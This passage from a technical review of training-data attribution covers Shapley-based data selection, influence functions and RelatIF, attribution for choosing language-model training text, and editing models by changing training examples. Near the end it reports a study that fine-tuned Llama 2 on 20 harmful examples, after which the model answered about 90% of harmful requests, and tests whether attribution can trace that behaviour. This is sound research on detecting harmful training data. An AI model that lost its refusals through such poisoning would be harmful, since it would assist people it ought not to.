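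In the second scenario, owners 1 and 2 both get leave-one-out scores of zero, for the same reason that repeated documents score low. Yet deleting both owners' data would lower accuracy from 100% to 1/3. When a method scores a group by adding up its members' influences, it can instead count near-duplicates several times, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*.

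Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that for any list of Shapley values and any two different subsets, there exist two performance functions that produce those values but disagree about which subset is better. So without further assumptions, no selection rule that uses only Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing. This is a worst-case result over all conceivable performance functions, but real models may behave more regularly.

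Their experiments with logistic regression show that Shapley values are better for removing bad data than for choosing among good data. On clean datasets, the examples with the highest values did slightly better or worse than an average random subset, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When the researchers flipped many labels, the same method came close to the best random subset or beat it. They also prove that Data Shapley finds the best subset if the data splits into good and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers performance, and the number of examples to keep equals the number of good ones.

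Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, propose keeping a separate Shapley value for each training example on each validation case. Averaging an example's values across cases would give its ordinary Shapley value. Their method, NASH, instead adds up the selected examples' values for each case and applies a curve with diminishing returns, such as 1 − e^(−λx), to each total. It repeatedly adds the example that most increases the sum of these transformed totals.

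In the second scenario above, owners 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for A and for B, and owner 3 has a value of 1 for C. With λ = 2, the pair of owners 1 and 2 scores 1.73, while owners 1 and 3 score 2.13, so NASH picks the better pair.

On natural datasets, NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size tested, including when fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B. NASH took 53 seconds to select 10,000 of 20,000 examples using 5,000 validation cases, not counting the time needed to compute the Shapley values, which is far longer.

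### Choosing text for language models

Two methods from 2024 brought this kind of selection to language models. DsDm, by Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, estimates datamodels for a target task and uses them to select the pretraining documents predicted to help most. LESS, by Xia and colleagues, chooses examples for instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. It uses cosine similarity to compare the gradients of candidate examples with those of a few examples of the target task. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients, so badly fitted examples don't rank highly merely because their gradients are long.

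*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) used DsDm to choose pretraining text for a 760-million-parameter model. The selected text gave much better results than random text at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA). The test had no other baseline, so it doesn't show whether a simple text filter would have done as well.

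The benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes such filters. In its pretraining test, each method selected web documents using LAMBADA as the target. A 1-billion-parameter model then trained on those documents for 200 steps, starting from an early or a later checkpoint. The table shows average accuracy on seven other tasks and compute relative to random selection.

| Method | Uses attribution | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Compute |
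|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1× |
| Keyword search (BM25) | No | 47.5% | 50.3% | 1× |
| Educational-value classifier | No | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07× |
| MATES | Yes | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13× |
| Similarity of internal representations | No | 47.5% | 50.2% | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | Yes | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11× |

MATES trains a small model to predict influence scores, which takes much less compute than calculating gradients for every document. Every method beat random selection, but by no more than 1.1 percentage points, and the methods differed from each other by even less. The table also overstates the methods' advantage, because Jiao and colleagues report each one at its best setting for how much randomness to mix into the selection. With a poor setting, attribution methods could do worse than random selection.

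Attribution did less well in the fine-tuning test. Each method chose instruction examples to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model for one of three targets: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Method | Compute | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 1× | 60.2% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| Keyword search | 1× | 59.5% | 60.2% | 62.5% |
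| Weighted representation similarity | 6× | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.9% |
| Gradient similarity | 11× | 58.4% | 57.8% | 65.5% |
| LESS | 11× | 60.0% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

LESS scored slightly below the random average on all three targets while using 11 times the compute. The three random selections varied by up to 1.5 percentage points on MMLU, so most of the small differences in the table could be noise, but these results show no benefit from the extra compute.

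### Testing data on small models

Another way to choose data is to train a small proxy model on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset that gives the best result. This requires no attribution, but it works only if large models respond to the data in the same way as small ones. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten datasets. The smaller models used 175 times less compute. R² is the share of the variation in the large models' losses that the small models' losses explain, with 1 being a perfect fit.

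| Test data | R² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | 0.65 |

Small models could be informative even when their accuracy on a task was no better than guessing, because their loss still varied with the data. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, were much less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The ten datasets also differed greatly (they included scientific papers, books and Wikipedia), so ranking them was easier than choosing between two versions of the same filter.

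Attribution scores from small models were useful too. On ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller to predict how the largest network would respond to changes in its data. The linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, but 0.21 is already low, so the predictions were weak to begin with and became only slightly worse. This doesn't contradict Bejan and colleagues' finding that model size considerably changes which examples have the highest self-influence.

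In language models, the learning rate can reverse a comparison between datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, explain why by considering a single training step:

**change in validation loss ≈ −η · (ḡ_val · g) + (η²/2) · (g · H_val · g)**

Here g is the training gradient, H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss, and η is the learning rate. The first term is −η times the validation-averaged influence, with the identity matrix in place of H⁻¹. The second term depends on curvature and grows with η², so it can reverse the ranking of two datasets when the steps are large.

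The researchers compared 23 ways of mixing, filtering and deduplicating text, and tuned the larger models separately for each. The Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three families of small models with much lower ones. The researchers recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual for these tests. The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this works for today's much larger models.

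### Whether attribution is worth its cost

In November 2026, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argued in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should guide the choice of pretraining data, but not by simply giving more weight to the highest-scoring documents. They rely on earlier studies and report no new experiments.

A document's past contribution to a model can differ from its future value. A text that taught a model to add may be useless once the model can add, while a calculus text that contributed nothing early on may become useful later. A score for past contribution therefore doesn't measure the value of changing the data, which depends on the current model, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training budget.

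A ranking is also useful only for the run it was computed on, since the next run may use different documents and a different model. They argue that a property the influential documents share, such as showing the steps of a solution, could carry over. If experiments confirm that the property helps, a simple classifier can detect it in new text without computing gradients.

Matlin and colleagues also insist on counting the full cost, including the compute spent on discovering the property. They propose the following test:

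1. Compute attribution scores on a collection of 10 billion tokens and identify a candidate property.
2. Build a classifier for the property and use it to choose text from a separate collection of 20 billion tokens.
3. Train models on this text and on the choices of cheaper methods, with at least three seeds each.
4. Let the cheaper methods spend the compute saved on attribution on extra training or on trying other data mixtures.
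5. Count attribution as successful only if it does better on new tasks that test the target ability, without losing much elsewhere.

They write that their position fails if attribution can't win under these conditions. For the methods that need fewer resources, the proposed accounting includes the resources used to apply a classifier but not those used to build it. That is reasonable for a developer who can download a classifier, but it favours methods that someone else has already spent resources developing.

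There is a strong case for the methods that need less compute. In DATE-LM, the educational-value classifier had the best result at the later checkpoint and nearly the best at the earlier one, for 7% more compute than random selection. Gradient similarity needed 11 times as much. A developer with that much compute could instead train for much longer, and more training on ordinary text might well gain more than a few tenths of a percentage point. Classifiers and keyword searches also work on newly collected text straight away. Small training runs directly test whether a dataset improves a model, while attribution only estimates this and adds errors of its own.

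Attribution's defenders have two reasonable replies. Jiao and colleagues suggest that methods that adapt as the model changes could gain more over a long run, and a test of 200 steps can't rule this out. Matlin and colleagues add that attribution could reveal opposing effects within a broad category of text, which would cancel out in a test of the whole category. MATES shows that attribution can take little compute, but MATES had the smallest gain over random selection at the later checkpoint.

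For now, it makes sense to start with a classifier or keyword search and check the result with small training runs. Attribution is more worthwhile when those methods give conflicting results, or when nobody understands why a dataset helps.

### Matching the action to the example

| Kind of example | Typical scores | What to check | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | High self-influence, but lower if similar examples repeat the mistake | Have someone inspect the label and look for similar errors | Correct it, or remove it if the right label is unclear |
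| Duplicate | Little leave-one-out effect for each copy; group totals may count the copies several times | Search for near-identical inputs, including in the test set | Keep one copy, unless the repetition reflects how common the case is |
| Rare but correct | High self-influence; large positive influence on a few similar cases | Confirm the label and measure accuracy on the rare group separately | Keep it and collect more like it |
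| Borderline | Signed margin near zero | Ask a second person to label it | Keep it if they agree; otherwise record the ambiguity or set it aside |
| Harmful to the target | Negative validation-averaged influence despite a correct label | Retrain with less weight on the group, then without it, and test other uses of the model | Reduce its weight or remove it for this target only |

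## Finding the examples behind one prediction

Local explanations of quite different predictions often list the same few outliers first. Much of the information in each explanation is therefore global, even though it is supposed to explain one prediction.

To see why from the influence formula, suppose H is the identity matrix, so that influence is the dot product of the training and test gradients. Test case A has the gradient (1, 0) and test case B has the gradient (0, 1), so their gradients are orthogonal.

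| Training example | Gradient | Influence on A | Influence on B | A, divided by length | B, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary example 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary example 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The outlier ranks first for both test cases, although its gradient points 53 degrees away from A's and 37 degrees away from B's. It ranks first because its gradient is 5 units long, while the others are about 0.9. Dividing each score by the length of the training example's gradient removes this advantage, and the ordinary example that matches each test case then ranks first.

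### How much the lists overlap

Barshan and colleagues measured how often different predictions shared the same influential training images, using a logistic regression on MNIST digits and a small image network on CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the five training images with the highest positive influence. On CIFAR-10, only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places in these lists, so each appeared in about ten lists on average. The network gave these images' labels a mean probability of 0.511, so it fitted many of them badly.

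The MNIST lists included 4,984 images with a mean probability of 0.268. The mean was 0.168 for the images ranked first, so the classifier probably misclassified most of the digits that supposedly helped it most.

A third model predicted the language of a surname from its letters. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training examples, including Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, were all Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese. They may well have affected the prediction, but they do little to explain why the model classified Vasyukov as Russian.

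### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues' remedy is relative influence, or RelatIF. They set a limit on how much the model as a whole may change, then look for the training example that can change the test loss the most within that limit. In the first version, the limit applies to the parameters:

1. Extra weight ε on example i shifts the parameters by −εH⁻¹g_i and changes the test loss by −ε · I(test, i).
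2. If the shift can be no longer than δ, then ε can be no larger than δ/‖H⁻¹g_i‖ in either direction.
3. The change in test loss is proportional to ε, so it is largest at the limit, where its size is δ · |I(test, i)| / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖.
4. Every example has the same δ, so it drops out of the ranking.

This leaves the score

**I(test, i) / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖**

The second version limits the change in the model's losses instead, so it doesn't depend on the units of the parameters. It applies to models that output probabilities and are trained on the loss −log p. It replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, F, which is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, using labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. F is close to H when those probabilities are accurate.

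The limit applies to the expected squared change in loss, which is ε² · (g_i · F⁻¹ F F⁻¹ · g_i). One F⁻¹ cancels the F in the middle, leaving ε² times the example's self-influence. The same steps as before then give

**I(test, i) / √I(i, i)**

The two denominators, the size of the parameter shift and the square root of self-influence, are global scores, so relative influence is a local score divided by a global one.

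Both versions are forms of cosine similarity, which ignores length. The first ranks examples by the cosine of the angle between the test gradient and the parameter shift. The second uses the angle between the test gradient and the training example's gradient, with angles and lengths measured using F⁻¹. If H and F are the identity matrix, both reduce to dividing by the length of the training example's gradient, as in the table above.

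If length is ignored, a training example with the gradient (0.001, 0) would get a perfect 1 for test case A, although deleting it would change almost nothing. The five-point fit has only one parameter and so only one direction. The second version therefore gives every point a score of either 8.7 or −8.7 on the test case (6, 12), and the outlier no longer stands out.

On real data, RelatIF made the lists far more varied. The CIFAR-10 lists now included about 26,430 different images, more than half the training set, with a mean probability of 0.928. (These figures are from the paper's text, but its table gives 26,381 and 0.910 for the first version, and 26,550 and 0.920 for the second.) For "Vasyukov", the top examples became Russian names such as Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov, which the model had classified correctly.

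Barshan and colleagues also tested whether these examples affected the predictions. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, they removed the top-ranked training example and retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed. For comparison, they also tested each digit's nearest neighbour, the training image with the most similar pixels.

| How they chose the example to remove | Rise in loss on the test digit | Size of parameter change | Overall change in training losses |
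|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, second version | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes. RelatIF's choices had about 80% of the effect on the test digit and about a tenth of the effect on everything else. The standard errors in the first column are between 0.002 and 0.003, so the differences there could be partly noise, but the tenfold differences in the other columns are too large to be noise. Barshan and colleagues ran this test only on logistic regression, where influence estimates are most reliable.

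The RelatIF paper describes its method's examples as more intuitive than those of influence functions, but it doesn't test this on people and calls a user study beyond its scope. Its evidence is the smaller overlap, the higher probabilities and a selection of examples printed side by side.

### What the correction hides

Someone debugging a model may want to see the outliers. If a mislabelled image affects hundreds of predictions, the ordinary influence function puts it at the top of hundreds of lists of influential examples, while RelatIF moves it down. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a data scientist who suspects bad data might want both lists.

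Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues measured this effect in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024). Class outliers are training examples with a high loss, typically because they share features with more than one class. The researchers planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages to test which methods could find the cause of a prediction. One rule labelled all French messages as spam, and another did the same for short messages containing a question mark.

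After checking that the model had learned a rule, they explained its predictions on messages that met the rule's condition. The correctness score is the share of training examples in the explanation that also met the condition, whether or not their labels followed the rule. In a separate test with photos of dogs and fish, they measured how similar the examples were to the test image and how much the explanations for different images overlapped. With five examples per explanation, the results were:

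| Method | Similarity to the test image | Overlap between explanations | Correctness on text messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

RelatIF gave the most similar and most varied examples, but it mostly missed the messages from which the model had learned the rule. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to the messages' high losses, caused by planted labels that conflicted with the rest of the data. They argue that class outliers should stay in the explanation when the test case is ambiguous in the same way.

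In principle, RelatIF can rank an outlier first. For a test case with gradient (0.6, 0.8), the outlier in the first table scores 1, ahead of the ordinary examples at 0.68 and 0.86. But a large dataset is likely to contain a well-fitted example whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the test gradient, and that example can outrank an outlier however short its gradient is.

The similarity scores come from photos and the correctness scores from text, so the trade-off may look different when both are measured on a single task. RelatIF can also help with debugging. When Barshan and colleagues' image network mistook a red truck for a car, RelatIF returned several red cars of a similar shape and shade. These examples suggest a specific fix, such as adding more red trucks to the training data.

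### Influential examples and similar examples

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training examples that most resemble the test case. Poché and colleagues write that influential examples have proved "more relevant to the model" than similar ones. The evidence they cite is Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues' *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), which compared 14 ways of scoring training examples on six datasets of images, text and tables. It used three tests:

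- **Model randomisation.** The researchers ranked the training examples once with a trained model and once with a model whose parameters were random. A score that ignores the model gives the same ranking both times, so a correlation near zero is a pass.
- **Identical class.** The top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the test case.
- **Identical subclass.** The researchers merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model on those. The top-ranked example should come from the same original class as the test case.

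The last two columns show the share of test cases that passed, averaged over datasets and models.

| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of last hidden layers | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
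| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

These results don't support the survey's statement as it stands. Only the model randomisation test checks whether a score depends on the model at all. Raw-input distance failed it and influence functions passed, but so did similarity in the last hidden layer, an obvious improvement on raw distance. The correlation for hidden-layer similarity reached about 0.6 on one dataset, while the correlation for influence functions stayed near zero on all of them, which gives the survey's claim some support. But a random ranking would also have a correlation near zero, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

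On the other two tests, influence functions did much worse than last-layer similarity. Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training examples with extremely large gradients. These examples ranked at the top for test cases of every class.

The removal test on MNIST is more relevant to the survey's claim. Removing the most influential example raised the test loss about twice as much as removing the nearest neighbour, though the standard errors are large and the neighbours were chosen by comparing raw pixels. RelatIF also finds examples that don't closely resemble the test image. On CIFAR-10, only 3–6% of its top examples were among the test image's nearest neighbours in pixel distance, compared with 26–35% on MNIST, where similar digits tend to have similar pixels.

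Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, which did best on both class tests. Part of its success on the identical class test is built into the formula, however. For logistic regression, they show that

**cosine of gradients = (cosine of prediction errors) · (cosine of inputs)**

The prediction error is the list of class probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, the first cosine is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. If the inputs are images, whose pixel values are never negative, an example from the wrong class can't get a positive score. Last-layer similarity lacks this advantage because it doesn't use the training labels. The subclass test is fairer in this respect, because matching the merged label isn't enough to pass it.

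Dividing the influence function by length doesn't always fix it. On Hanawa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the influence function passed the identical class test for 10% of images, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. RelatIF, which does this division, passed for 12%, while the cosine of gradients passed for 99%.

Long gradients can't explain that gap, since both scores remove their effect, so the cause must lie in the Hessian. When the researchers used the Fisher matrix instead, as Barshan and colleagues do in deriving the second version of RelatIF, the figure was 93%. A poor estimate of the inverse Hessian may plausibly explain the gap, and is worth checking for before concluding that relative influence doesn't work on a network.

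Both class tests measure whether an explanation looks sensible. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people would distrust a cat explained by a dog, but their experiments had no human participants. Training on a photo of a dog can lower the model's loss on a photo of a cat by helping it learn how the two classes differ. An influence score that ranks the dog photo first would fail such a test even though it describes the model correctly.

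### When the explanation fits a whole class

Representer points, which split a network's raw class score among the training examples, have a similar problem. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) used them to explain four CIFAR-10 test images that the network had put in the same class. All four explanations listed the same three training images in the same order.

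An example's representer score is α_i · (f_i · f_test), where only f_test, the test image's last-layer output, changes between test images. A trained network gives images of the same class similar last-layer outputs, so these vary much less than α_i, which is large for training examples that the model fits badly. The scores therefore explain why the network chooses that class in general, but reveal little about why it chose it for a particular image.

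The method adds weight decay when it refits the last layer, and changing the strength of that weight decay also changed the examples. A developer could therefore get different explanations of the same prediction by changing a setting that wasn't part of the original model.

Sui and colleagues' alternative includes the inverse of the last layer's Hessian, so badly fitted examples dominate less, and it doesn't need the added weight decay. With this method, the four images received different lists of training images, although one training image still came first in two of them. Most of the evidence that the explanations became more specific comes from illustrations like this.

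### Language models

Long gradients also cause problems in language models. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned three models with up to about 1 billion parameters and used small sets of training examples to explain 1,000 outputs from each model. They scored each set by how closely a weighted mixture of its examples' gradients could reproduce the output's gradient.

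With the ten most influential examples, the squared error was nearly 200 times the squared length of the target gradient. It was 1.8 times that squared length with ten random examples, 1.03 times with the ten least influential, and less than 1% of it with the ten that keyword search (BM25) ranked highest. Choosing a less repetitive set from the 100 most influential examples reduced the error, but it was still far higher than with random examples.

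The scoring rule exaggerates the contrast because the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a mixture can't scale down long gradients that point in similar directions. Near-zero gradients always give an error close to 1, however irrelevant the examples are. The huge error for the influential examples confirms that their gradients are very long, but doesn't show that their directions are wrong. The score was still useful for sets that reproduced the target better than a gradient of zero would, because one training step on such a set usually made the model's original output more likely.

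Many methods for language models now routinely divide by gradient length. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), for example, replaces TracIn's dot product of gradients with their cosine similarity. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested scores corrected for gradient length on cases where they knew which sentences the model had learned from. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right.

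To isolate the pattern, they took each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracted its influence on a nearly identical wrong one, "The boy hurt herself". Anything that affects both sentences equally cancels out. This is another way of making an explanation local, and it corrects for more than gradient length. Without the subtraction, the ranking worked poorly for reflexives like "himself" and for words like "anymore" that need a negation.

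The results still varied widely. In the largest model, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the target pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but only up to 30% did for reflexives. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as ones about a boy hurting *his* knee. Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, because the test sentences differ in the word that matters, but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

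The length correction introduced its own bias. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the sentences ranked highest for facts in a model trained on Wikipedia were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the correction, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

The direction of a gradient can depend more on the kind of answer a question calls for than on the question's subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and structured data. Across eight language models, gradients from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, compared with about zero for gradients from the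 same benchmark with different kinds of answer.

The gradients in this study covered only the answer. The figures are averages over whole datasets, so results for individual questions may differ. Still, someone who asks why a model answered "B" to a chemistry question could easily get a list of other questions with the answer "B". Subtracting each training example's influence on a wrong answer in the same format, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with sentences, might remove much of this effect, but Kim and colleagues didn't test it.

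## Changing a model through the examples behind its behaviour

Data-based model editing changes a behaviour by changing the training examples behind it and retraining the model. Direct weight editing instead alters the parameters of the finished model. This takes less compute but, according to *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), is brittle and can lower the quality of the model's output.

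Data-based editing relies on a local explanation to choose the examples:

1. Collect queries that define the behaviour, each with an answer that displays it.
2. Rank the training examples by their average influence on the loss for these answers.
3. Change the examples at the top or the bottom of the ranking.
4. Retrain from the same starting point, with the same settings and data order.
5. Make the same change to an equal number of random examples, retrain again, and compare the two models on new queries.

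As in data curation, only the difference from the random edit is evidence that the ranking helped.

### Four ways to change an example

Deletion leaves an example out of training, and reweighting multiplies its loss by some factor, such as 2. Both change how much the model learns from the example. Relabelling changes what the model learns by keeping the input and replacing the class label. Rewriting does the same for text by keeping the prompt and replacing the response.

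The outlier (5, 1.2) in the five-point fit shows why this matters. To predict the effect of a new label, the influence formula uses the new gradient minus the old one:

**predicted change in parameters = −H⁻¹(g_new − g_old)/n**

At the fitted slope of 1.2, the outlier's gradient is 24. Changing its label from 1.2 to 10 would make the gradient −20, so the predicted change in slope is 44/(11 · 5), or 0.8.

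| Change to the outlier | Predicted change in slope | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | +0.44 | +0.80 |
| Double its weight | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Change its label to 10 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

The prediction for the new label is exact because the curvature of a squared error depends on x but not on y. Deleting or doubling the outlier changes the total curvature, a change the formula leaves out.

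Changing the outlier's label can also move the slope further than changing its weight. Any positive weight keeps the slope between 0.24 (the slope through the outlier alone) and 2 (the slope without it), while a new label can produce any slope.

### Flipping a single prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a classifier's decision. Their method estimates how much removing each example would change the predicted probability, sorts the examples by that estimate, and adds up the changes until the prediction would cross the decision threshold. A slower version then updates the parameters as if that set had been removed, recalculates the estimates and looks for a smaller set within the first.

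*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) adapted the faster version to relabel training examples instead of removing them. Both papers used logistic regression on text and retrained the model to check each result. The table shows their results with word counts as the input, and the removal results use the slower version. The percentages are of all test cases, but the average set size covers only the cases where the method found a set.

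| Task | Training examples | Average number to remove | Flipped by removal | Flipped by relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6,920 | 151 | 78% | 72% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 18,000 | 177 | 91% | 75% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 | 60% | 87% |
| Essays, top grade or not | 11,678 | 134 | 11% | 40% |

The average set to remove was between 1% and 4.4% of the training data across all the tasks and both kinds of input that Yang, Jain and Wallace tried. The method seldom found a set for the essays. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, suspect this is because the data was imbalanced, with only a tenth of the essays having the top grade.

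Sometimes removing one training example was enough to change a prediction. The classifier wrongly labelled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". It would have labelled the review positive if one example had been removed from the training data, a review that called another film an "overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could use such findings to contest a decision. For instance, a student with a low essay grade could argue that the example responsible has nothing to do with their essay.

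When Yang, Xu and Yu compared relabelling with removal on the same test cases, the best removal method needed between 4.6 and 8.3 times as many examples as relabelling. A simple explanation comes from logistic regression, where deleting an example removes its gradient weight of 1 − p, and p is the probability of its recorded label. Relabelling removes that weight and also adds a weight of p in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. With p = 0.95, relabelling therefore changes the gradient 20 times as much as deletion.

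On loan applications, Yang, Xu and Yu's method found a set of training examples to relabel for only 61% of test cases, and retraining confirmed the flipped prediction for 49%. These results don't support their claim that relabelling under 2% of the training data can "always" flip a prediction.

A set of training examples whose relabelling flips a decision may also reveal a bias in the data. In the loan data, the researchers gave 40% of applicants an arbitrary tag X and the rest tag Y, then marked 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. For misclassified applicants with tag X, an average of 60% of the examples to relabel came from this corrupted group, compared with 23% for tag Y.

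But the examples in a set may have no obvious connection to the decision. In a test with 1,000 deliberately wrong labels, a classifier mistook "We will never forget their heroism" for hate speech. Correcting the label of one training example, "TRUTH NO LIE", would have fixed this. That label was wrong, but few people would have guessed that it affected this prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace add that several different sets may flip the same prediction, and that when training involves randomness, the set may depend on the random seed. An institution could reasonably answer a complaint about one set by pointing out that its examples are correct.

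### A classifier that votes with its examples

Su and colleagues avoid influence estimates by changing the classifier. They train a neural network as usual, then pass its internal representation of each input, taken from just before the output layer, to a simpler model that makes the decision. One option is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), in which the k most similar training examples vote on the label.

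One can flip a kNN decision without retraining by removing the nearest examples that share the predicted label until the vote changes. Su and colleagues also tried decision trees and a method that gives each input the label of the nearest cluster of training examples. They tested all three methods on toxic statements and on sentence pairs, where the task is to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. For comparison, they ran the two removal methods of Yang, Jain and Wallace on the same representations.

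| Classifier and method | Toxic statements: flipped | Median set size | Sentence pairs: flipped | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Nearest cluster | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Logistic regression, faster removal method | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,447 |
| Logistic regression, slower removal method | 26% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |

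Only kNN succeeded in every case with sets of a manageable size, and its accuracy was within 1% of the network's on both tasks. For the toxic statements, the cluster method had to remove about nine-tenths of the training set, so a user learns almost nothing from the result. The removal methods' failure on sentence pairs is less informative because Yang, Jain and Wallace designed them for two classes and this task has more.

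The perfect score for kNN is also limited to the effect of removing examples from the vote. The network had already learned its representations from all the training data, including the examples that Su and colleagues removed. Retraining it without them could change the representations and give a different result. Feldman and Zhang found that retraining only the last layer missed nearly all the memorised photos, which suggests that this effect can be large.

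### Negative results in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on two 7-billion-parameter language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with 230 harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the model answered about 90% of other harmful requests, up from 0.24%.

The top-ranked training example for a harmful answer should then have been one of the 20. The three influence methods tested ranked one of them first at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a ranking by similarity of internal representations. The influence methods succeeded more than 90% of the time when harmful and harmless examples were equally common, but that isn't much help for finding rare causes.

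Li and colleagues give three reasons: the Hessian approximation has errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a large change in parameters need not change what a model writes. They didn't test EK-FAC, a more accurate approximation that might have done better. This detection test also measured whether a ranking found the harmful examples, not whether deleting them would have restored the model's refusals.

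In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested deletion more directly. They tried many attribution methods to find the fine-tuning examples behind broad habits of the OLMo language models, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal or telling users their feelings are valid. Removing the examples and retraining often had very little effect.

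One possible reason is that the model still learns the habit from the remaining data. With two copies of the outlier in the five-point fit, deleting one raises the slope by 0.3, but deleting both raises it by 1.1. Thousands of examples may similarly contribute to a broad habit, many of them too weakly for a ranking to identify. The model may also have learned the habit before fine-tuning, although Rosser and Lee repeated some key experiments on a model that had only been pretrained.

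A reader who commented on Rosser and Lee's post tried a quick replication and found that removing bold formatting from the right examples helped. This is weak evidence, because the reader couldn't reproduce the original difference in bold text between the models, but it suggests changing the examples instead of deleting them.

### Rewriting the responses

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They defined it with 300 questions, most with unknown answers or false premises, each paired with a short reply declining to answer.

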